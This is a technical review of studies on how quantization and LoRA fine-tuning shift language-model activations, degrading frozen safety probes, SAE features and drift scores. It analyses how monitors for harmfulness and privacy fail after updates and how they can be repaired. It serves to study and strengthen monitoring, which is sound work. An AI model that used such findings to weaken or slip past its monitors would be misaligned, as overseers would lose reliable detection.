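Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, tested the effects of rank and norm separately in both random and trained adapters. They first added random Gaussian matrices of rank 4 to 256 to Qwen3-0.6B and measured its loss on text, which depended on the norm of the update and not on its rank. This is expected because random matrices have no preferred direction, so raising the rank at a fixed norm only spreads the update over more random directions.

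The result didn't carry over to trained adapters. The norm still mattered, but adapters of different ranks now damaged the model's general text prediction by different amounts. To find out why, Koubbi and colleagues looked at where the adapters read their input. In each layer they took the input direction to which the original value matrix (one of the attention matrices) responds most strongly, and calculated

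(*d*/*r*) × (share of that direction's squared length inside the adapter's input directions).

A random update scores 1 on average. The trained ones scored above 1 throughout, and at ranks 8 and 32 the score rose during training. Koubbi and colleagues conclude that adapters interfere with the model's dominant features and that this makes the model forget. The interference follows from the measurement. It is plausible that this causes forgetting, but alignment and forgetting could both increase during training without one causing the other.

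They also measured drift in the residual stream as the relative distance ‖*Y* − *X*‖/‖*X*‖ on 512 held-out samples, with no rotation allowed. The first layer to exceed 20% was on average about layer 28 at the start of training and about layer 16 at the end. The starting value is not very informative, because Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers and the calculation returns the last layer if none exceeds the limit. Based on the final value, drift after the same training run would typically be below 20% for a frozen probe at layer 10 and probably larger for one at layer 20.

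Training choices other than rank can change the size of an update considerably. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) compares two non-standard ways of initializing an adapter before reinforcement learning. Both use the strongest directions of the original matrix, but PiSSA also scales them by the matrix's singular values, while OLoRA does not. Removing the scaling reduced the drift in the model's behaviour and made collapses in reward less severe. The learning rate also affected the size of the updates. Two rank-16 adapters from different laboratories may therefore change the weights by quite different amounts.

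### Equal size, different direction

The cleanest comparison of a trained update with a random one comes from *Quantizing Looped Transformers* (Li, 2026). Li studied Huginn-3.5B, which sends its activations through the same block of layers 32 times. At the start of each pass, an entry matrix combines the current state with the original prompt. (Li calls this matrix an adapter, but it is part of the original model and unrelated to LoRA.) The whole signal passes through the entry matrix, whereas the rest of the block, the core, has the usual residual connections, so an error there is added to an otherwise intact signal.

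Li made rank-4 updates at both places, some random and some trained for 50 steps of next-token prediction on the GSM8K maths problems. Li then rescaled every update to a norm of 8.59, which was divided between two matrices in the core updates, and counted how often the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's.

| Rank-4 update, norm 8.59 | Agreement, entry matrix | Agreement, core |
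|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.8% | 95.8% |
| Trained | 13.4% | 77.8% |

The trained update changed about three times as many predictions as the random one at the entry matrix (86.6% against 28.2%) and about five times as many in the core (22.2% against 4.2%). The two updates had the same rank and norm, so the difference must come from their directions or from how the norm is divided among the four directions in each. This is good evidence that tests with random adapters can badly underestimate the effect of trained ones.

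It is less clear how far this carries over to probes. Li measured outputs, and we can't tell from a changed token prediction how far the activations moved along any particular probe. Some of the changed predictions may even be improvements, since training on maths problems is meant to produce them. Rescaling could also have made the trained update much larger than it was after 50 steps. Huginn also feeds its own errors back 32 times, so the entry-matrix figures in particular are weak evidence about an ordinary transformer. The core figures are more relevant, though they also come from a looped model.

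### Frozen probes under twelve updates

Duan's study of activation monitors tested trained adapters and quantization on the same probes. A monitor here is a probe that watches for a safety-relevant property while the model runs. Besides harmfulness, Duan built monitors for three other properties:

- **Privacy**: whether the text contains personal information.
- **Refusal-compliance**: whether a prompt from XSTest is unsafe or only sounds that way.
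- **High stakes**: whether a situation is of high or low consequence, using synthetic prompts made from matched templates.

Five of the twelve updates are quantization schemes: INT8, NF4, GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8, which rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits. Duan also trained three rank-16 LoRA adapters, one for following general instructions, one for refusing unsafe requests and one for rewriting text to remove personal information. The merged versions of these adapters are three more updates, and the twelfth is a QLoRA adapter for safety. The safety and privacy training data did not overlap with the monitors' data.

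With two models, four monitors, six layers and five probes for each combination, the full grid would have 2,880 cells. Gemma lacked public checkpoints for GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8, which removes 360 cells and leaves 2,520. Duan kept every probe frozen and counted both big drops, where AUC fell by 0.05 or more, and operational failures, where the final AUC was below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drop | Operational failure |
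|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The gap between quantization and adapters doesn't depend on the exact threshold for a big drop. When Duan varied the threshold from 0.03 to 0.07, the share of big drops stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every adapter family. The gap appears in both models. Quantization had little effect at any of the six depths, while adapters degraded probes at most of them. Retraining the safety adapter with three seeds changed the median loss by at most 0.024. But the 1,680 adapter cells come from only eight adapters in the main grid, four for each model, so the percentages could differ with other training data or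 longer training.

Probes that read the model's response may degrade more than probes that read the prompt. In a check on 12 cells, AUC fell by 0.082 for response probes and by 0.030 for prompt probes.

The merged adapters serve as a control for software. Merging adds the update to *W* and stores the sum in 16 bits, which may round away small changes, and the model then runs without a separate adapter. Neither the rounding nor the change in how the model runs had a noticeable effect. The median difference between matched cells was zero, and only three of 720 cells had a big drop in one version but not the other. The damage therefore comes from the learned change to the weights rather than from how an operator serves it. This control can't show which aspect of the change does the harm, because the change has the same size and direction in both versions.

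Duan calls QLoRA especially damaging and infers that quantization becomes riskier when combined with adaptation. The table doesn't establish this, because the QLoRA row contains only a safety adapter, while the LoRA row pools three adapters with different purposes. A fair comparison would use only the safety adapter from the LoRA row. If that adapter had caused big drops in 54% of its cells and the other two in 38%, the pooled LoRA rate would still be 43%, and QLoRA would have added nothing.

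### Why some monitors failed more than others

Big-drop rates varied even more between probes than between updates. Duan's rates for each monitor include the quantization cells, which make up a third of all cells but account for only 16 of the 768 big drops. The range for adapters alone can therefore be calculated from the published counts.

| Monitor | Median AUC before update | Median change in AUC | Big drop, all updates | Big drop, adapters only (calculated) |
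|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 82–86% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 50–54% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 31% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 8–12% |

A privacy probe, in other words, almost always suffered a big drop after adapter training, and a harmfulness probe did about half the time.

The monitors fail in exactly the order of their starting AUC, which suggests that a wider initial separation between classes protects a probe. A probe with an AUC of 0.993 can lose some of its wide margin without misranking many prompts. Suppose that the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width and that an update shrinks the gap between them by 20%. The AUC would then fall by 0.053 for privacy, 0.045 for harmfulness, 0.028 for high stakes and 0.018 for refusal-compliance. Only the fall for privacy would count as a big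 drop.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the privacy probe's median loss is almost four times that of the harmfulness probe, and equal shrinkage would make it only 1.2 times as large. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow, surface-level property that may occupy directions with little variance, which training can displace easily. Duan also notes that two of the seven adapter conditions directly retrain how the model handles such information. The second reason looks weak, because in a smaller grid of 216 cells the privacy probes lost between 0.13 and 0.15 under each of three updates, at least two of which were not privacy adapters. Refusal-compliance also stayed stable under training that targeted refusals.

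### Does size explain the split?

Duan attributes the gap between quantization and fine-tuning to what each method preserves. Quantization is designed to keep the model's outputs the same, which seems to keep the activations in place as well. Fine-tuning doesn't have this constraint and can turn the activations away from the direction that the old probe uses. Duan also finds that retrained probes recover most of the loss, which fits this explanation. But Duan reports neither the norms of the updates nor the drift in the activations, so the adapters may simply have been larger perturbations than quantization.

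Figures from other studies make that a serious possibility. INT8 and NF4 moved activations by 2% to 11% in *One Vector or Many?*, while the adapters of Koubbi and colleagues moved them by more than 20% in the upper layers. The models and amounts of training differed, so the comparison is rough.

If an update blurs a probe's scores like random noise, a small loss of AUC grows with the square of the error. The median loss was 0.0021 under INT8 and NF4 and 0.0374 under LoRA, about 18 times as much, so the error under LoRA would need to be about four times as large. Four times the drift under INT8 and NF4 is between 8% and 44%, and what Koubbi and colleagues measured is well within that range. By this rough calculation, size alone could produce a gap of this order.

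The pattern across monitors is harder to explain by size. In the smaller grid, the privacy adapter lowered the harmfulness probes' AUC by only 0.017, and those probes degraded mainly under the safety-style updates. The privacy probes degraded about equally under all the updates. If the updates differed only in size, a larger one should have degraded both kinds of probe more. This suggests that the direction of an update matters too, as Li's equal-norm comparison does for outputs. Both size and direction probably contribute to the split, in unknown proportions.

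Existing adapters would be enough to estimate how much of the damage comes from the size of a trained update and how much from its direction. A researcher could scale down the update until it moves the activations only as far as NF4 does, then rerun the frozen probes. If the probes did as well as under NF4, the extra damage at full strength would come mostly from the update's size. If many still failed, the direction learned in training would be the better explanation, and the probes should still mostly work under a random update scaled to the same drift.

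## When the internals move but the behaviour does not

If rounding a model's weights changes its activations but not its accuracy on test questions, researchers disagree about what to call the result. Those who use task accuracy as the reference call the drift score's warning a false alarm, while those who want to protect an internal finding, such as what an SAE feature responds to, call the change damage that the accuracy test missed.

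### The case for judging drift by behaviour

The argument for judging drift against accuracy is that activations matter because they determine what the model does. A network can change internally without changing its behaviour, because later layers may ignore some directions or undo a change. Almost any change to the weights moves the activations a little, so drift will nearly always be above zero. The drift score alone can't separate important changes from trivial ones, so researchers need an outside reference such as accuracy, which users notice.

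*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) turned this argument into a test. It requires a similarity score to respond to changes that affect how a network functions (sensitivity) and not to other changes (specificity). As *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) explains, the researcher trains a simple classifier on each version of a representation, then uses a rank correlation to check whether the score tracks differences in the classifiers' accuracy. Ding and colleagues found weaknesses in every score they tried, and in some settings all the scores seemed to fail.

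*Geometric Stability* shows why specificity matters. Raju trained image classifiers with and without sharpness-aware minimization, which favours weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. On the CIFAR-100 image set, accuracy stayed between 77.0% and 78.1% at every setting, but CKA with the ordinary version fell as low as 0.765. That is a drift of more than 20% in models with nothing wrong by the behavioural standard. However, CKA was already down to 0.772 at the weakest setting, so two ordinary training runs might differ just as much.

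### What Raju's noise test shows

*The Geometric Canary* gives the most direct evidence that drift tracks accuracy. Raju added Gaussian noise at 51 levels, from 0 to 0.50, to 26 sentence-embedding models and measured both drift and accuracy at judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The Spearman correlation between drift and lost accuracy was 0.927 for the RDM score, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes distance. For 15 causal language models, the correlations were 0.915, 0.912 and 0.903.

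| Noise level | Accuracy loss | RDM drift | CKA drift | Procrustes drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| 0.10 | 0.4% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.15 | 1.4% | 11.5% | 9.0% | 23.2% |
| 0.20 | 2.8% | 20.8% | 17.1% | 31.5% |
| 0.30 | 9.4% | 48.8% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| 0.50 | 22.5% | 81.3% | 77.2% | 71.6% |

These are averages over the 26 models. (The main text names SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, as the task, while the table's caption names STS-B, which is about how similar two sentences are.)

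The correlations between drift and lost accuracy are less impressive than they look, because both rise with the noise. Any quantity that rises with noise would correlate strongly with lost accuracy, including the noise level itself. Raju doesn't report a harder test, which is whether the models that drift more at a fixed noise level also lose more accuracy.

The accuracy measure is also limited because it relies on a refitted probe. A sentence-embedding model doesn't write answers, so Raju trained a logistic regression on the embeddings and tested it on held-out sentences. In a "stable" case, the information is therefore still easy to read, but an old probe may no longer work.

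### Early warnings and false alarms

Raju then compared how much noise it took for each score to show more than 5% drift, which Raju counted as a warning. The RDM score passed 5% at a lower noise level than CKA in 19 of the 26 models, and the two tied in the other seven. Raju concludes that the RDM score detects structural damage before the model fails.

The lead is very small, though. On average, the RDM score passed 5% at a noise level of 0.123 and CKA at 0.136. The 51 levels are 0.01 apart, so the difference is little more than one step. Even among the 19 models in which the RDM score led, the average lead is only about 0.018. We would expect a lead this small if the two scores followed curves of similar shape and one was scaled up slightly. On these models, RDM drift is indeed larger than CKA drift at almost every noise level.

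Procrustes distance gave the earliest warning, at an average noise level of 0.040, but Raju counts this against it because of its rate of false alarms. Raju measured this rate on language models with random LoRA updates, counting drift above 5% as a false alarm if accuracy had fallen by less than 1%. Procrustes distance gave a false alarm in 44% of these stable cases, compared with 7.3% for both the RDM score and CKA. A figure caption gives 38.7% for Procrustes distance and 6.5% for the RDM score, out of 124 stable cases. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, though for the RDM score it hardly matters, since the difference is between nine cases and eight.

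CKA has the same low rate as the RDM score, so the low rate is no reason to prefer the RDM score. Procrustes distance has a high rate largely because of its units, which make a 5% limit much stricter for it than for the other two scores.

The definitions of early warning and false alarm also overlap. If we interpolate in the table above, the average accuracy loss at a noise level of 0.123 is about 0.9%. That is below the 1% limit under which Raju would call an alarm false. A typical early warning from the RDM score would therefore count as a false alarm if we applied the LoRA definition to the noise experiment. (Individual models may differ from this average.)

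The alarm looks like a warning because the noise keeps increasing. In a sweep from 0 to 0.50, any alarm that goes off early enough comes before a loss of accuracy. But an operator quantizes a model once, and the drift then stays the same. An alarm at a 0.9% loss of accuracy doesn't predict further damage unless something continues to change the weights.

### Thresholds that give each score the same false-alarm rate

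A fairer comparison would give each score its own limit. The researcher measures drift with each score across many harmless changes and sets that score's limit at the 95th percentile of its measurements. Each score then has a false alarm rate of about 5% on harmless changes, and the researcher can compare how many harmful changes each one detects.

Much of the difference between the scores would then disappear. Gröger and colleagues point out that a score's percentile doesn't change when we replace the score with any increasing function of it. Suppose that RDM drift were always 2.2 times the square of Procrustes drift, and that 95% of harmless changes gave a Procrustes drift below 10%. The same 95% would give an RDM drift below 2.2%. A new change would exceed one limit exactly when it exceeded the other, so neither score would give earlier warnings or more false alarms.

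Real scores aren't exact functions of each other, so some difference may remain. Raju estimates it well in a separate analysis of the LoRA experiments. The AUC, here the probability that a harmful change produces more drift than a harmless one, was 0.990 for the RDM score, 0.988 for Procrustes distance and 0.987 for CKA. Units don't affect the AUC, and on this measure the three scores are practically equal.

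At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the RDM score caught 90.2% of the harmful changes and Procrustes distance caught 85.4%. Raju treats this as evidence that the RDM score's advantage is real and gives no corresponding figure for CKA. The paper doesn't state the number of harmful cases either, but the percentages would fit 37 and 35 out of 41, a difference of two cases.

A common limit of 5% can also be far too generous. Usama and Chang (2026, *The System Prompt Illusion*) studied how system prompts, the instructions that precede a user's message, change the activations of 17 models. They counted a layer as changed if CKA fell below 0.95, which is the same 5% limit. As a check, they compared activations under identical prompts and got an average CKA of 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003, which puts the limit about 16 standard deviations below the average. (They write 300, which doesn't follow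 from their figures.) A limit two standard deviations below the average would be 0.991, so a drift of 0.9% would already be unusual.

Choosing which changes count as harmless is the difficult part, because it reopens the original disagreement. If harmless means that accuracy didn't fall, the researcher has already assumed that accuracy is the right standard. If the researcher instead sets the limit from repeated runs of the same model with tiny numerical differences, almost any quantization will exceed it. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also proves that calibrating similarity scores against their chance level can reverse which of two pairs of models looks more alike, if the chance levels differ enough.

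### The case for protecting the internal finding

The opposing argument is that a model's good answers are no evidence that a frozen SAE or probe still works on it. Interpretability researchers make claims about activations rather than answers, for example that a certain feature responds to legal language. A frozen SAE or probe reads only activations, and many different patterns of activation can lead to the same answer.

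The best evidence for this argument comes from frozen probes. In Shire and Kim's worst case, a publicly released model update raised a probe's false-positive rate from 1% to 15%. A model updated this way can still perform well, and testing its accuracy would then give the operator no reason to check the probe.

Duan found a similar mismatch between behaviour and SAE features after rounding the weights of Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits. Perplexity improved by 5.65%, but 18.7% of the active features fell below the 0.9 correlation that Duan requires for survival. Anyone choosing a quantization setting by perplexity alone would have preferred the 7-bit model to the original. Perplexity also improved by 6.3% to 6.7% on each of five random text samples, so the gain was not specific to one sample.

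This does not necessarily show unchanged behaviour, because an improvement of 5.65% is itself a change, and a larger one than the 3.99% rise in perplexity at 6 bits. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so better predictions on some can hide worse predictions on others. Duan compared the scores that the original and rounded models gave to possible next tokens and found clear differences.

| Bits | Change in perplexity, 256-token blocks | Change in perplexity, sliding window | Average change in a token's score | Features that survived |
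|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | +0.8% | 0.31 | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | −6.5% | 0.58 | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | −3.5% | 1.00 | 51.3% |

Raising one token's score by 0.58, with the others fixed, multiplies its odds of being next by about 1.8. The changes in token scores grow steadily as bits are removed, and so does the loss of features. Perplexity did not reveal the damage, but examining the model's outputs more closely would have given a warning.

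*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity scores, measures behaviour more finely by comparing the probabilities that two models assign to each possible answer, not just their accuracy. Drift in the internals that looks like a false alarm because accuracy has not changed may match a real change in these probabilities. Researchers would probably disagree less about false alarms if they stopped using a single average as their measure of behaviour.

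The short blocks create a separate problem, because the first tokens of each block have no earlier text to help predict them. In Duan's second test, the window of 2,048 tokens moved forward 512 at a time, so most tokens had at least 1,500 tokens of context. The 7-bit improvement remained, so the block boundaries did not cause it. But the 6-bit result changed from a decline to an improvement, so even the direction of the behavioural result can depend on how the researcher measures it.

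In the sliding-window check, Duan measured perplexity with a longer context but did not measure the features again. The original model's perplexity was suspiciously high in both tests. One possible cause is a missing start-of-text marker, which Gemma models are sensitive to. If the original model was impaired, rounding could have improved its predictions by accident, and we could learn little from the result about a Gemma model in ordinary use.

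The loss of these features can't yet be called "damage", because Duan didn't test whether the changes would mislead anyone who used the features for steering or auditing. Duan names that test as the next step. At 7 bits, none of the lost features fell below a correlation of 0.5, and a feature at 0.89 still shares about 79% of its variance with the original. Work on pruned models by Borobia and colleagues (2026), which Duan cites, gives some reason for caution, since a feature's survival did not necessarily predict how much it mattered when they switched it off.

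### The layers that move most may not matter most

Both sides need to know which internal changes affect the output, and activation patching is the usual way to find out. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer.

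Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, used patching to compare how far activations move with their causal importance. They added typos, scanning errors and similar noise to maths problems, leaving the weights unchanged. For each layer, they measured how far the noise moved the average activation. They also restored the clean activation at that layer and counted how many of the answers that the noise had made wrong became correct again.

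In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, the two models where patching worked reliably, patching helped less in the layers that moved more (correlations between −0.72 and −0.88). Gemma-2-9B showed the opposite pattern (+0.39), but restoring all of its layers at once repaired only 60% of its errors, so Labiosa and colleagues do not treat that model as a reliable test.

The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they appear because neighbouring layers behave alike. Labiosa and colleagues estimate that a model's layers amount to only three to five independent observations. The Phi-3.5 result is also puzzling, because they describe its drift as larger in the early layers than in later ones, and patching worked best at layers 1 to 8. That pattern would normally suggest a positive correlation.

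Early layers may also have an advantage in this test, because a clean activation at layer 3 improves the input to every later layer. A clean activation at layer 28 can't correct the outputs of earlier layers, and the model may reuse their stored results for each new word it writes.

With three further kinds of typo, final-layer drift was about four times as large in Llama-3-8B (0.066 to 0.105) as in Phi-3.5 (0.016 to 0.023). Yet 87% to 90% of Llama's correct answers stayed correct, compared with 60% to 72% of Phi-3.5's. A drift limit that suits one model may therefore be badly wrong for another.

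Some evidence suggests that larger internal changes do have larger effects on behaviour. Usama and Chang replaced the activations of the five layers that a system prompt had moved most with those from a run without the prompt, then did the same for the five layers it had moved least. Replacing activations in the most-moved layers changed the output more in 16 of the 17 models. But they used only ten coding questions per model and scored the outputs by roughly counting lines that looked like code. The result may also follow from the method, because replacing an activation with a nearly identical one can't change much.

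A moderate difference between activations can also have a large effect on the output. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) swapped late-layer activations between two contexts in a Llama model. More than 95% of the predicted tokens then matched the context that supplied the activation, even though the two activations were only moderately far apart. This is partly because late layers are close to the output. Still, none of these results supports inferring causal importance directly from how far a representation moves.

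### How the use of a measurement settles the question

Whether a drift of 8%, for example, is a false alarm depends on how the model or the measurement will be used. Raju recommends the RDM score for routine monitoring but suggests Procrustes distance for security-critical systems where any change deserves investigation.

| Use | What to check after the weights change | Drift is a false alarm if |
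|---|---|---|
| Answering users' questions | The answers themselves, one by one | The answers are as good as before |
| Blocking harmful prompts with a frozen probe | Recall and false positives at the old threshold | Both stay within limits fixed beforehand |
| Claiming that harmfulness is linearly readable | A refitted probe | The new probe works as well as the old one did |
| Explaining behaviour with one SAE feature | The feature's activity and the effect of switching it off | Both stay close to the original |

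In each row, the researcher can check what matters directly, and a general drift score is only a substitute for that check. The score is most useful when the direct check takes a lot of work, for instance because nobody has labelled any prompts.

These results give a user who only wants good text no reason to avoid the 7-bit Gemma model, provided the perplexity gain also holds in normal use. A researcher who relies on a strong feature can probably keep its old interpretation, since most strong features survived even at 6 bits. But if an audit depends on one of the weak features that fell below 0.9, the researcher should check what that feature now responds to before using it on the 7-bit model, however good the perplexity is.

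## Telling a real change from an artefact

Suppose a researcher quantizes a model, recomputes the direction for harmful requests and finds that it has moved by 12%. The model may now represent harm differently, but a 12% shift can have at least four causes, and each needs its own control.

| Cause | What happened | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation noise | The instrument depends on its random seed or its sample of texts | Refit it on the unperturbed model with other seeds and texts |
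| Moved direction | The information is still there, but the old instrument reads the wrong direction | Fit a new probe on the perturbed model, or map the new activations back onto the old ones |
| Lost information | No probe of the same kind can read the property any more | Fit the new probe, and check that the same procedure and amount of data succeed on the original model |
| Changed inputs or numerics | The two runs differ in something other than the weights | Keep the weights fixed and change only the prompt format, padding, batch size or number format |

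### Estimation noise

In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov measured refit noise for steering maps that make Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B write less toxic text. The simplest map is a difference-of-means vector built from 2,000 non-toxic and 2,000 toxic comments. The more complex maps group each set of activations into clusters of similar points, then pair toxic clusters with non-toxic ones using optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions with as little overall movement as possible. These maps push each token's activation along a mixture of the paths between paired clusters, usually giving nearby clusters more weight.

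Makarov averaged the push over 4,000 token activations and recorded how far this average moved, as a fraction of its length. To measure the refit noise, Makarov refitted the full-precision maps with four other clustering seeds and on four random 80% samples of the data. Repeating this for three layers, five cluster counts and two sets of prompts gave 120 refits of each kind. The refit noise is the larger of the median shifts for the two kinds of refit.

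Quantizing to INT8 changed the average push by 2% to 3%, no more than refitting at full precision did. Quantizing to NF4 changed it by 11% to 13%, which is 2 to 4 times the change from refitting.

An 80% sample is a mild test, though, because it contains most of the full set's texts. For a mean of *N* points with variance *v* each, the difference between the mean of an 80% sample and the full mean has variance (1/0.8 − 1)*v*/*N*, or 0.25*v*/*N*. The difference between the means of two separate samples of *N* points has variance 2*v*/*N*, which is eight times as large, so those means typically lie √8 ≈ 2.8 times as far apart. The NF4 shift is 0.7 to 1.5 times this larger distance. Rounding the model to 4 bits therefore moved the vector about as far as collecting a new set of comments would have.

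The right comparison depends on the claim. Makarov fitted the maps for both precisions on the same comments, so much of the sampling error should cancel. The simple difference of means involves no random seed, and NF4 moved it by nearly the same amount. The shift is therefore a real effect of quantization on this vector. But it is poor evidence against the general claim that toxicity has a direction in these models, because estimates of that direction were already uncertain by at least this much.

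Some measurements are too unstable for the test to work. In most of Makarov's maps, larger clusters get more weight, which keeps the average push close to the simple difference of means. In maps without this weighting, changing only the clustering seed moved the push by 12% to 29%. The NF4 shift was indistinguishable from this noise, so reporting the shift alone would have wrongly attributed the clustering's instability to quantization.

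Steering tests show the same problem. Makarov compared maps carried over unchanged from full precision to NF4 with maps refitted on the NF4 model. For three of the four maps, the difference in toxicity was never significant. For the map without size weighting, the refitted version left more toxicity in four of six comparisons. Makarov refitted each map only once, so the extra toxicity may have come from one unlucky refit rather than from refitting in general.

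### A direction that moved

If a frozen probe fails and a new probe of the same kind succeeds, the information is still there. Duan's finding that new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost performance in 42 cases rests on this fraction:

(new probe's AUC − frozen probe's AUC)/(original AUC − frozen probe's AUC).

At 98.1%, a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would return to about 0.948.

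The fraction of lost AUC that a new probe recovers is unreliable for individual cases when the loss is small. With about 150 test prompts in each class, the standard error of an AUC near 0.95 is roughly 0.014. The harmfulness probes' median loss was only 0.024 AUC, so an error of 0.01 in the new probe's AUC would change the fraction by about 40 percentage points. The median fraction over 42 cases is more reliable, but a few cases could have poor recovery even if the median is high.

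Duan also repaired old probes without any labels. The method, called realignment, has three steps:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the original and the updated model, and pair the two activations for each prompt.
2. Fit a map *A* that turns each updated activation *x*′ into an estimate of the original one.
3. Apply the old probe to *Ax*′ on separate test prompts.

Duan fitted one map for each model, update and layer, and tested 216 combinations. The probe had degraded enough to need repair in 111 of them, and realignment repaired it in all 111. As controls, Duan replaced the fitted map with a random rotation or with a map fitted to mismatched pairs of activations. Both made the probes much worse, so not just any map will repair a probe.

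The realigned score is *w* · (*Ax*′), which equals (*A*ᵀ*w*) · *x*′. Realignment is therefore a new linear probe with weights *A*ᵀ*w*, fitted to imitate the old probe's scores rather than to predict labels. Its success shows that the distinction the old probe drew is still linearly readable. It doesn't show that the update merely rotated the activations, unless *A* is restricted to rotations.

Duan illustrates the drift with two-dimensional plots in which the updated activations still separate by class but shift away from the originals. This shift can't fully explain the lower AUC, because a shift common to all prompts leaves their ranking unchanged. The drop must come from changes that differ between prompts.

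### A lenient rule for repair

Duan counted a probe as repaired if the method recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. A harmfulness probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would pass at 0.90, with half of the loss remaining. Read literally, the second condition would also let it pass at 0.75, which is lower than the 0.85 it had before the repair.

The AUCs after repair are therefore more informative than the count of 111 out of 111. Realignment brought the privacy probes, which had lost the most, back to between 0.853 and 0.861, close to their original 0.855. The harmfulness probes returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, slightly above their original 0.951. These probes would have passed a much stricter rule. Duan describes the figures as the best label-free results, so they may slightly overstate the recovery if they were chosen from several versions.

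Duan gives the number of repairs for the high-stakes and refusal-compliance monitors (24 and 9) but not the repaired AUCs. A restored AUC also doesn't show that the old threshold works again.

### What a new probe can and can't show

Training a new probe can produce any direction that separates the labels, so the new probe may detect alarming words where the old one detected harmful intent. If the update weakened the model's representation of intent but left its representation of words intact, the recovery fraction could still be high.

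More flexible probes make this problem worse because they can learn to compute the property from other information in the activations. If the activations recorded only which words a prompt contains, a large neural network trained on them could still learn to recognize many harmful requests, even though the activations contain no representation of harm. The probe's accuracy would then depend partly on what it learned in training, as well as on the information the model had retained.

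One safeguard is to use the same type of probe, amount of training data and settings on both models. Another is to measure how much of the original probe's advantage over a baseline the new probe keeps. The baseline could be a text-only classifier, such as the one Tsatsos used. If this classifier has an AUC of 0.80, the original probe 0.95 and the new probe 0.90, then the new probe has kept about 95% of the original AUC but only two thirds of the advantage over the text-only classifier.

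A new probe trained on the perturbed model can fail even if the information is still there. It may have had too few training examples, or the model may now encode the property in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The evidence that the information is gone is stronger if the same procedure works on the original model and a more flexible probe also fails on the perturbed one.

In Raju's noise test on sentence-embedding models, the noise caused a real loss of linearly readable information about sentiment. Classifier accuracy fell by 22.5 points at the highest noise level, and a moved direction can't explain the fall because Raju fitted the classifier on the noisy embeddings.

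### Drift as an equivalent amount of noise

Scores in different units become easier to compare if we ask how much Gaussian noise would produce the same drift. Interpolation in Raju's tables has already matched INT8 to noise at about 0.03 and INT4 to about 0.06, and the same method works for the random adapters. On the RDM score, for example, INT8 caused a drift of 2.1%. The noise sweep gives 1.2% at a noise level of 0.02 and 4.9% at 0.05, so the equivalent level is

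0.02 + 0.03 × (2.1 − 1.2)/(4.9 − 1.2) ≈ 0.027.

The table repeats this calculation, which is not Raju's, for the other scores and for the random low-rank updates.

| Perturbation | RDM score | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.030 |
| INT4 (NF4) | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| LoRA, rank 8, scale 0.02 | 0.083 | 0.071 | 0.069 |
| LoRA, rank 64, scale 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
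| LoRA, rank 8, scale 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 8, scale 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

When the three equivalents agree, the perturbation looks like ordinary noise on these scores. They agree for both quantization schemes and, more roughly, for most of the random adapters. When they disagree, the change probably has some structure that noise lacks. The clearest case is the largest adapter, whose equivalents range from 0.23 to 0.39.

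The value of 0.39 is imprecise because Procrustes drift rises by only 3.4 percentage points between noise levels of 0.30 and 0.40. An error of one percentage point in the measured drift therefore shifts the equivalent noise level by about 0.03, which is too little to explain the gap between 0.39 and 0.26. Low rank can't fully explain the gap either, because the rank-8 update at half the scale behaves like noise.

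Averaging over models can also make the measures disagree about the equivalent noise level. Suppose a perturbation left half of the models untouched and did as much damage to the other half as noise at 0.50. The mean drifts would then be half of those at 0.50, and the equivalent noise levels would be 0.20 for the RDM score, 0.19 for CKA and 0.15 for Procrustes distance, even though no individual model had changed in a way that differs from noise. This mixture doesn't explain the result for the largest adapter, where Procrustes distance gives the highest value, but other mixtures might. Interpolating separately for each model would avoid the problem, but Raju's published tables contain only averages for these experiments.

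A single probe can behave quite differently even when three global scores match, because a trained update may push activations along the probe's direction. In Li's looped transformer, random updates did far less damage than trained updates of equal norm. The noise levels apply only within Raju's experiments because the scale of the noise is unknown.

### Base models and their chat versions

Raju also compared 23 pairs of models, most of them a base model and its instruction-tuned version. RDM drift averaged 25.1% and CKA drift averaged 12.9%. Raju attributes the drift to training, but the two models in a pair may not have received the same text.

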